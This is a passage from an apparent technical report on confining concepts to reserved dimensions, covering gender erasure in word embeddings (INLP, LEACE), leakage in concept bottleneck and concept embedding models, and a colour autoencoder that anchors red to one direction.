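Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested more directly whether gender could still be read from such embeddings. They first used ordinary vectors to find the words that lean most towards "he" or "she", excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. Then they checked whether they could still tell from each word's "debiased" vector which way it had leaned. Besides GN-GloVe, they tested hard debiasing, a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues that finds a gender direction in a finished embedding and sets every neutral word's projection on it to zero.

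In one experiment, an algorithm given no information about gender sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters. In another, a classifier that can fit curved boundaries trained on 1,000 words and then predicted the gender lean of 4,000 others.

| | Clusters that match gender: ordinary vectors | Clusters: debiased vectors | Classifier accuracy: ordinary vectors | Classifier: debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
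| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Hard debiasing | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |

Gonen and Goldberg mention that people can use GN-GloVe without its last coordinate, but they don't say whether they left it out of these tests. If they kept it, the classifier could have gotten some of the gender information from that coordinate, so 96.53% may overstate how much remained in the rest of the vector. Hard debiasing doesn't have this problem, because it has no reserved coordinate and the tested words have no component along the gender direction, yet the classifier was still 88.88% accurate.

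Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing moves each word relative to the gender direction but barely changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" may end up as close to "he" as to "she" but remain near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also lean female in the original vectors. In GN-GloVe, the share of male-leaning words among a word's neighbours still correlated with the word's original bias at 0.736, compared with 0.773 in ordinary GloVe.

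In the toy model, features occurred independently and a reserved dimension could hold a feature by itself, but in text, gender correlates with occupations, hobbies and many other topics. The GloVe loss requires the embedding to represent these topics, so a classifier can infer gender from them even if no other coordinate stores gender directly. Confining gender completely to its reserved dimension would mean removing some of the information about these topics from the other coordinates.

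The 2022 version of the thesaurus method also had a gender dimension, with male words at one end and female words at the other. People's ratings of how stereotypically male or female an occupation is correlated more strongly with this dimension than with the he–she direction of ordinary word2vec. Şenel and colleagues then deleted the dimension, debiased the remaining vectors and used them to predict people's occupations from short biographies.

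With ordinary vectors, how often the classifier recognised a person's occupation differed between genders by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Debiasing alone reduced this gap to 8.7 points, and debiasing with the gender dimension reduced it to 6.6, while accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.7%. Reserving a dimension therefore seems to help with debiasing, but a probe might still find gender in the remaining dimensions even when the gap in occupation predictions is smaller.

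### Erasing gender from a finished embedding

Another response to Gonen and Goldberg was to search for every direction that reveals gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, which gives a weight vector *u*, and removes that direction from every word vector:

*x* → *x* − (*u*·*x*) *u* / |*u*|²

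After *u* is removed, the classifier can no longer use it, but a new classifier can often predict gender from another direction. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) trains that new classifier, removes its direction too, and repeats the process until new classifiers can no longer predict gender.

On GloVe vectors for words that lean towards one gender, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% before INLP to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten learned directions with ten chosen by hand from pairs such as "woman-man" and "she-he". A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after they removed the learned directions, but still 80.7% accurate after they removed the hand-picked ones. They conclude that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender information in word embeddings. A single reserved direction therefore does not contain all the gender information, even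 if it represents gender accurately.

INLP passed most of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The words no longer clustered by gender, and the accuracy of a curved-boundary classifier like the one Gonen and Goldberg had used dropped to chance. But Ravfogel and colleagues found that a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Neighbourhoods also kept much of their gender pattern. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

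INLP also removes more than it needs to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a linear regression example where INLP's solution is not optimal. It proposes instead a contest between a predictor, fitted to be as accurate as possible, and a projection, chosen to make that predictor as inaccurate as possible. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution that needs neither repeated training nor a contest.

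### What equal averages guarantee

The central theorem in *LEACE* is that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex training loss, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. The standard losses for training linear classifiers are convex.

One half of the proof shows that if men and women have the same mean vector, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's mean vector, so both classes get the same average output. Because the loss is convex, replacing all the outputs for a class with their average can't increase the loss. Doing this for both classes gives a constant guess.

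Making the class means equal is therefore enough to erase a concept. The LEACE formula does this with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, it removes only one direction.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, a language model from 2018, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

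For an embedding with a reserved dimension, LEACE can enforce part of the containment test. For example, running it on the other coordinates of GN-GloVe would guarantee that a linear probe trained on the same words with a standard loss learns nothing about gender from those coordinates. This guarantee has three limits.

The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Suppose that on one coordinate, male-leaning words have the values −2 and 2 and female-leaning words have −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can't use the coordinate to lower its training loss. But the absolute value separates the two groups perfectly, and a network with two ReLU units can compute it. Even a threshold at 1.5 classifies three of the four words correctly, because the theorem is about training losses and not about every possible cut-off. *LEACE* includes a conjecture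 that no method can block all nonlinear probes without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

This matters for deep networks because their later layers process the output of earlier ones nonlinearly. *LEACE* therefore also describes a procedure that erases a concept from the input to every layer in turn. In the language model LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. This shows that the model depends on information about part of speech. An older erasure method, which does more damage to other information, raised the loss to 3.24, so the size of the increase also depends on the method.

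The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the means. On new data, the class means can differ slightly, and a probe may detect the difference.

### Gender within an occupation

The remaining limit is that men and women can have the same mean vector overall but different ones within a subgroup, such as nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020, and in their biography experiments they trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen occupation.

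Results in *LEACE* are consistent with such a leftover. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies reduced an occupation classifier's gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap again to 0.158.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, recently proved that no eraser can avoid this conflict completely. Suppose a set of biographies contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men are nurses. To hide gender from linear probes within each occupation, male and female nurses must have the same mean, *m*_N, and male and female surgeons must have the same mean, *m*_S. The overall means are then:

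women: 0.8 *m*_N + 0.2 *m*_S

men: 0.2 *m*_N + 0.8 *m*_S

The difference is 0.6 (*m*_N − *m*_S). To hide gender in the whole set, this difference must be zero, but then nurses and surgeons have the same mean and a linear classifier can't tell them apart. Whenever gender and occupation are associated, an eraser can therefore hide gender overall, hide it within each occupation or keep occupation readable, but it can't do all three. The same applies to topics in word embeddings that correlate with gender.

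He and colleagues measured the effect in four image models, applying LEACE to their representations for 85 pairs of face attributes. In all four models, a probe could still detect the erased attribute among images with the same value of the other attribute. They also tested chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE, a probe applied to all patients together predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have, which makes the erasure look successful, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

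Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, without making the tube much easier for a probe to predict within a diagnosis. It leaves the correlation between diagnosis and tube in place, so a probe on all patients can still predict the tube better than chance.

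## Image classifiers with a unit or axis for each named concept

Unlike a word embedding, which only has to fit counts of neighbouring words, an image classifier has to pick the right class. Training can use any unit for that purpose, including one reserved for a concept. Two designs from 2020 reserve units or directions for concepts. A concept bottleneck model assigns each concept a unit and computes the class from those units alone. Concept whitening assigns each concept a direction by rotating a layer until chosen axes line up with examples of the concepts.

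### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design with two parts. The first, *g*, predicts a score for each labelled concept from the image *x*. The second, *f*, predicts the class from those scores, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Almost any network can be converted to this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards its label. There are three ways to train the two parts.

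- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and *f* to the class, using the true concept labels as *f*'s input. *f* meets the scores from *g* only at test time.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, freezes it, and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the class loss plus *λ* times the concept loss. If *λ* is zero, the result is an ordinary network.

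Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray columns show root mean square error, and the concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear probes.

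| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy by a few points on birds. The units also predicted their concepts more accurately than probes trained on an ordinary network did, so they pass the placement test.

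The bird figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Koh and colleagues cleaned the attribute labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network could therefore score well by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without detecting wing colour.

The design's main attraction is that people can correct it. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can overwrite that score, and *f* then computes a new grade. Such corrections also test whether the concept scores causally affect the grade. On x-rays, replacing just two concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when all ten were replaced, because its *f* had learned from true values. But in a joint model with *λ* = 0.01,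 replacing the scores with true values slightly increased the error, so *f* must have relied on something in the scores other than the concepts.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, left the rest of the network free and changed one layer. If *z* is that layer's output for an image, *μ* its average over the data and *Σ* its covariance matrix, the new output is

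*z*′ = *Q*ᵀ*W*(*z* − *μ*), where *W*ᵀ*W* = *Σ*⁻¹ and *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

Subtracting *μ* centres the data. The matrix *W* whitens them, which means that every coordinate gets a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, so this step leaves the same freedom as the loss of a word embedding does. Concept whitening uses labelled examples to choose the rotation *Q*. Its column *q*ⱼ becomes axis *j*, and training maximises

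Σⱼ (average of *q*ⱼᵀ*W*(*z* − *μ*) over the examples of concept *j*)

Training alternates between two steps. The network learns its ordinary task with *Q* fixed, and after every 20 batches of images, *Q* is adjusted slightly towards the concept examples with everything else fixed. The concept labels therefore only rotate the layer and don't train the network to learn concepts that its task doesn't require.

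The axes have to be at right angles, so they fit overlapping concepts poorly. Suppose the average whitened vectors for "aeroplane" and "sky" have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. In the best pair of axes, each axis is 15 degrees from its concept's average, and the average aeroplane image scores 0.26 on the sky axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for such pairs and suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes.

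Replacing one layer with a whitening layer, then training for one more pass through the data, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of four standard networks that classify photographs of places. In a ResNet-18 with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. The ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity fell less steeply, from 0.94 to 0.35, so images of the same concept must also have become much less alike. Adding a concept loss to the ordinary network, without whitening, only lowered the ratio to 0.85.

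Chen and colleagues also measured how reliably images of a concept score higher on its axis than images of 79 other concepts, which they call purity. Their axes generally scored higher on this measure than directions found in an already trained network. Their measure is closer to this report's placement test than to its purity test, because an axis can rank all the aeroplanes first and still carry other information in the exact values.

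What an axis represents also depends on the depth of the layer. In the second layer, the top images for the "aeroplane" axis were pale objects on a blue background, and an image of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. In deeper layers, the same image ranked higher on the "bed" axis. An early layer can't compute the concept, so the rotation aligns the axis with the closest feature that the layer does compute.

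### How one score can signal a class

The problem with both designs is easiest to see with two classes and one concept. Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish crows from ravens, half the images show each species, and the only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true label is always 1 and doesn't help distinguish the species. A model that used only the concept would be right half the time.

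Suppose the unit outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.6 for ravens. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept prediction is correct for every image. But *f* can also identify every species correctly by classifying scores above 0.75 as crows and scores below it as ravens, which is called leakage.

Joint training encourages this leak. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the concept loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for a crow and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for a raven, or 0.31 on average. A score of 1 for both birds would make this zero. But the leak cuts the class loss from ln 2 = 0.69 to nearly zero, so it lowers the total loss whenever *λ* is below about 2.2. Raising *λ* doesn't solve the problem, because the scores can move closer together. With 0.99 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the average concept loss is only 0.02, and the leak lowers the total loss until *λ* reaches about 34. How close the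 scores can get while still leaking the class depends on how small a difference *f* can learn to use.

Because of the leak, correcting a concept score can make the model's answer wrong. For example, a user sees that a raven scores 0.6 for "black wings" and changes the score to 1. The model then changes its answer from raven to crow. If the user sets this score to 1 for every bird in the images, since they all have black wings, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

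### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't prevent this, even though *g* learns the concepts before training on the class begins. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image in the training and test data, so predicting from their true labels would give at most 50% accuracy, but the sequential model reached 69%.

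Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". The score therefore varies with the image's position along one direction, even when every image is on the same side of the boundary. The two scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images vary most. Position along that direction alone can distinguish odd from even with 86% accuracy.

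This can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of pixel values with random planes and defined each concept as lying on one side of a plane. Scores for these concepts were always better than the yes-or-no labels at predicting odd or even. With enough planes, accuracy approached the 99% of a network that sees the pixels directly. The yes-or-no labels also predicted better with more planes, so rounding the scores reduces the extra information that gets through but doesn't eliminate it.

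A third experiment used points with two features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a class boundary that cut across the concepts. A network given the true concept labels classified 74.5% of the points correctly. Accuracy was 95.9% when the network was instead given the scores of a sequentially trained concept predictor, although that predictor named the correct concept only 87.0% of the time. Squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered class accuracy to 89.5%, so how useful a concept appears to be depends partly on the output function.

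Two other remedies also failed. The first was to add an unlabelled unit for whatever the concept list lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, defined a concept for each as whether it was positive, and set the class to 1 if at least two were positive. They then trained a joint bottleneck model with only the first two concepts. These two determine the class unless they disagree, in which case the third decides it, so their true labels allow 75% accuracy. (They put the ceiling at about 83%, but their own network on the true labels got 75%.) The joint model exceeded 90%.

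They used the AUC to trace the source of the extra accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a random example with a concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 means no information. Each of the two units predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. When they added a third, unlabelled unit, its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, and in some runs it also carried information about the other two concepts. The wide spread probably includes runs in which the unit learned the missing concept with its sign reversed, since an AUC of 0 is as informative as 1. Either way, nobody could predict what the extra unit would learn. Even in a model with all three concepts labelled, each unit predicted the other two concepts with AUCs above 0.6.

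Concept whitening was the other failed remedy. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to tell whether a digit is below 4, and aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2". The network met all of Chen and colleagues' criteria for purity, but a classifier could predict "is a 1", "is a 2" or "is a 3" from any one of the axes.

One reason is that an "axis" in an image network is a map of values, one for each location in the image. The purity score averages this map into a single number, but later layers receive the whole map. The other reason is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, as in the earlier example of a coordinate whose absolute value revealed gender.

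Leakage also distorted the explanations. In the experiment with three numbers, every concept matters equally to the class, but the trained model gave the first one too much weight.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect any of this, as the crow and raven scores show. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures based on mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which is how much knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. The total uncertainty about *b* is its entropy, *H*(*b*). If *c*ᵢ is the true label of concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ the learned score and *y* the class, then concepts-task leakage is

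CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

A concept is supposed to be informative about the class, so the true concept label's information is subtracted and only the excess counts as leakage. In the crow and raven example, the score carries one bit about the species, the true concept label carries none, and the entropy of the species is one bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

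Interconcept leakage compares pairs of concepts in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues checked the measures by comparing them with the harm done by corrections. They replaced every concept score with the true label and recorded how far accuracy fell below that of a class predictor trained on true labels. The table shows two pairs of joint models, one that classified images of coloured shapes and one that used data like Mahinpei and colleagues' three numbers.

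| Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Class accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, *λ* = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapes, *λ* = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | about 33% |
| Three numbers, scores between 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Three numbers, unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | about 70% |

Both leakage measures could distinguish the models in each pair, which the usual accuracy figures can't do. Over eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, based on training a small network to predict each concept from all the other units, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. It also indicated leakage in models whose class predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts.

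Corrections don't always reveal leakage, though. In the crow and raven example, accuracy after correction is 50%, but a predictor trained on the true label also gets 50%, so there is no shortfall even though the leakage is total. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a bad response to corrections as proof of leakage, but don't treat a good response as proof that there is none.

With these measures they tested four causes of leakage. The first was weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as *λ* rose but levelled off above zero, and at very high values of *λ* it sometimes rose again or the model failed to learn the class. Unbounded scores leaked more than scores between 0 and 1, because they can hold more information than a yes-or-no label needs. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear *f* for a class that depends on the concepts nonlinearly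 increased it in 7 of 9. A linear *f* is popular because people can read its weights as an explanation, but if it is too simple for the task, training distorts the concept scores to compensate.

They recommend first training a class predictor on the true concept labels. If even a flexible predictor does poorly, the concept list is incomplete. If no more labels are available in that case, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

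### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, replace each score with a vector and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. For every image and concept, the network produces two vectors, *ĉ*⁺ for "present" and *ĉ*⁻ for "absent", and a probability *p* that the concept is present. The class predictor receives the mixture

*p* *ĉ*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *ĉ*⁻

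To correct a concept, a user sets *p* to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the model learns to respond to them.

The concept label directly supervises only *p*. The network computes both vectors from the image, so they can also carry any other information that helps predict the class. Such a model could give crows and ravens different "present" vectors for black wings. If a user then sets *p* to 1, the class predictor receives a vector that still identifies the species, and the answer stays correct.

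Parisini and colleagues found that the class accuracy of these models follows how much their vectors reveal about the class and has little to do with concept accuracy. They also cite the original work's finding that removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left accuracy essentially unchanged. In ordinary bottleneck models, stronger concept supervision reduces leakage. In these models, it reduced leakage in the concept probabilities but made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. The leaked information had moved from the probabilities, which users see, to the vectors, which the class predictor uses.

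On two of five datasets, they also found alignment leakage, in which the vector that matches a concept's true label reveals more about the class than the vector that doesn't. When a user corrects a concept, the model then gets more information about the class as well as the right concept, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model reasons from the concept.

### Limiting what a unit can carry

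The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no and train *f* on true labels. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, such models had leakage scores close to zero. The leakage measures subtract whatever the true labels reveal, so this is consistent with Mahinpei and colleagues' result for random planes, where the true labels themselves were informative.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep continuous units but penalise information that the concept doesn't account for. A standard concept loss asks that a unit be sufficient to predict its concept. A unit that encoded the entire image would satisfy it. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit's value *f*ⱼ(*x*), and add a third term to the joint loss. For a yes-or-no concept it amounts to

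*γ* · ½ (*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *t*)², where *t* is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

All images with black wings should therefore produce the same value. Suppose the unit outputs 3.5 for crows and 2.5 for ravens. The penalty is 0.125*γ* per image. Because of the noise, the best guess of crow or raven from the unit's value is right only 69% of the time, so the leak reduces the class loss by only about 0.11. With *γ* = 1, the penalty is slightly larger than this reduction. The same holds for a gap of any size, because the average penalty is never smaller than the information that gets through. If *γ* is below 1, a small leak still lowers the total loss.

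This result depends on the noise, because without it *f* could amplify a tiny gap that barely raises the penalty, as in the example with scores of 0.99 and 0.97. Almudévar and colleagues report that the penalty creates a bottleneck that standard models lack, and that corrections then change only the intended concept. But neither rounding nor the penalty adds concepts to the list, so if "black wings" is the only concept, a model without leakage has to guess between crows and ravens.

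### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance. A model limited to such a list will be inaccurate, so people won't use it. The paper argues that it is better to let the model use information beyond the listed concepts and control where that information goes.

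The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that corrections change and a remainder, *R*, and two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, is

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

This means the remainder holds everything the image *X* reveals about the class *Y* beyond the concepts *C*. The second, localisation, requires the part for a concept to add as much information about the class as the true concept does. It fails if the remainder holds a second copy of the concept, so it is a form of the containment test.

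Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under some assumptions, minimising the class loss with every concept set to its true value achieves sufficiency. Adding this term to the joint loss requires only one more pass through *f*. Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges anyway, because it is simpler for the model to read a concept from the place where its true value always appears than to learn to encode it again elsewhere.

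The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compared a model that had 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled units, trained with the extra term, with an independently trained bottleneck that had very little leakage.

| | Little leakage | 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC of the concept units | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Corrections raised the leaky model's accuracy further. Without the extra term, several leaky designs had stopped responding to corrections on the same task, although all of them responded when they had the full list of 112 concepts. Corrections can therefore improve a leaky model.

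The evidence about explanations is less convincing. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights in the class predictor. The leaky model and the independent one shared 4.31 of the five on average, nearly as many as two independent models with different random starts (4.45). Without the extra term, the leaky and independent models shared only 2.01. So the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the independent one does. But 500 units with weights too small for the top five can together still decide the answer, and they account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. The five listed concepts therefore give only part of the reason for a prediction, and a reader can't tell from the list how large that part is.

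Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage gives no better explanation when concepts are missing. The second point is only partly right, because a strict bottleneck explains the class less well, but its concepts are the complete basis for its own prediction, including its mistakes. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If that information leaks into the biopsy concepts, a doctor who checks them one by one won't find what drove the recommendation.

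The two sides also tend to mean different kinds of leak. In the model with 500 extra units, a correction overwrites the named unit and leaves the others unchanged, so with the extra training term, *f* learns not to depend on anything hidden in the named units. The information passes through the extra units instead. The crow and raven example shows how the cases differ, and each row assumes an ideal version of the design.

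| Design | Answer for a raven | Answer after a user confirms black wings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, one score per concept | raven | crow |
| Yes-or-no concepts | a guess | the same guess |
| Concept embedding model | raven | raven |
| Extra unlabelled units, trained with corrected concepts | raven | raven |

Only the first design fails when a user corrects a concept to its true value. The last two still work because the correction doesn't change the information that determined their answer, so their success after a correction is little evidence of whether "black wings" was the reason for that answer. All four would list black wings as the concept they found, but only the model with yes-or-no concepts has no other information to base its answer on.

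The training term can't fix a design in which corrections erase the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes. Joint models with one score per concept started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as more concepts were corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new images differ from the training images. For example, an unlabelled unit that has learned to recognise ravens by the background of their photographs will still influence the answer when the background changes, and the user can't correct it through any named concept.

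## A colour autoencoder with red fixed to one direction

Fraser and Wielopolski trained a colour autoencoder with a fixed vector for red, whereas concept bottleneck models fix only the label of a unit. Their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, needs labels for only a few examples of the concept. The network is small enough to check how deleting red affects every other colour.

### The network

Each input is a colour, written as its amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, so pure red is (1, 0, 0). An encoder with one hidden layer of 16 units turns the colour into a vector *z* of four numbers. The network then divides this vector by its length,

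*ẑ* = *z* / |*z*|

which puts every embedding on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. A decoder of the same size rebuilds the colour from *ẑ*.

The autoencoder needs four latent dimensions for a three-number input because its embeddings lie on a sphere. Colours vary in three independent ways, and fixing a vector's length removes one degree of freedom. Fraser and Wielopolski explain this in an earlier forum post, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*. They say there that they chose colour because every colour has exact coordinates and the relations between colours are known in advance (orange lies between red and yellow), which makes it easy to see whether the embedding preserves them.

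### The loss terms

The loss is the reconstruction error plus several penalties, each with its own weight. The assigned direction for red is *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Term | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | squared distance between input and output | every colour |
| Separation | average of (*ẑ*ᵢ·*ẑ*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | every colour |
| Anchor | 1 − *ẑ*·*v* | colours labelled red |
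| Subspace | sum of *ẑ*ₖ² over all dimensions outside a chosen set | colours labelled vibrant |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, *ẑ*·*u*), where *u* is a direction to keep clear | every colour |
| Anti-subspace | sum of *ẑ*ₖ² over the reserved dimensions | every colour |

The anchor term is 0 when a labelled colour is at *v*, 1 when it is at right angles to *v*, and 2 when it is directly opposite *v*. The separation term stops embeddings from bunching together, and its high exponent limits its effect to close neighbours. By the formula, two colours 8 degrees apart add 0.38 to the sum, while two colours 26 degrees apart add 0.00002.

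Fraser and Wielopolski trained two designs. The *anchored* design has four latent dimensions and uses only the first four terms. Its subspace term pulls vivid colours into the first two dimensions, where they form a colour wheel. The wheel makes the plots easier to read, but the method also works without the subspace term. The *isolated* design drops that term and adds the two repulsion terms, with *u* = −*v* and the first dimension reserved. It has five latent dimensions, and its encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 10 units.

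### The labels

Only a small share of the training examples carry a label. Each time the training procedure draws a colour (*r*, *g*, *b*), it labels that colour red with probability

0.08 [ *r* (1 − *g*/2 − *b*/2) ]⁸

Pure red therefore gets the label in 8% of its draws, orange (1, 0.5, 0) in 0.8%, and yellow (1, 1, 0) in 0.03%. Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels this unreliable to imitate those one might get for an abstract concept in internet text.

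On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples in a run (0.09%) had the red label. However, the examples are drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times. By the formula above, about 15 of the 83 labels fall on pure red and most of the others on colours close to it. A concept with thousands of different examples might need more labels.

### Two ways to remove red

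The first way, suppression, changes the embedding while the network runs. It subtracts the part that lies along *v*:

*ẑ*′ = *ẑ* − (*ẑ*·*v*) *v*

Suppose a reddish colour has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). Its inner product with *v* is 0.8, so suppression subtracts (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The result has length 0.6, so it no longer lies on the sphere.

The second way, weight ablation, permanently zeroes all the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. The network still normalises what is left, so the same colour ends up at (0, 1, 0, 0).

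They also differ on the side of the sphere opposite *v*. For a colour at (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the suppression formula would again give (0, 0.6, 0, 0), so the decoder would produce the same output for the two colours. The experiments avoid this by applying suppression only to embeddings within 90 degrees of *v*. Ablation cannot be limited in this way, because deleting a coordinate removes its negative values too.

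### Placement without purity

Red passes the placement test in both designs. In Fraser and Wielopolski's notebooks, it ended up close to its assigned direction in all 60 runs of each design, with each run starting from a different random state. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, which covers the anchored design, the anchor loss for red after training averaged 0.0029 and never exceeded 0.0072. By the anchor formula, red was typically about 4 degrees from its assigned direction and at most about 7. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, which covers the isolated design, the typical angle was about 3 degrees and the largest was 14.

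The table shows how much removing red increased the mean squared error for one selected model of each design. This error is the average of the squared errors in the three colour channels. Before the removal, it was at most 0.001 for every colour in the table.

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
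| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Mid-grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

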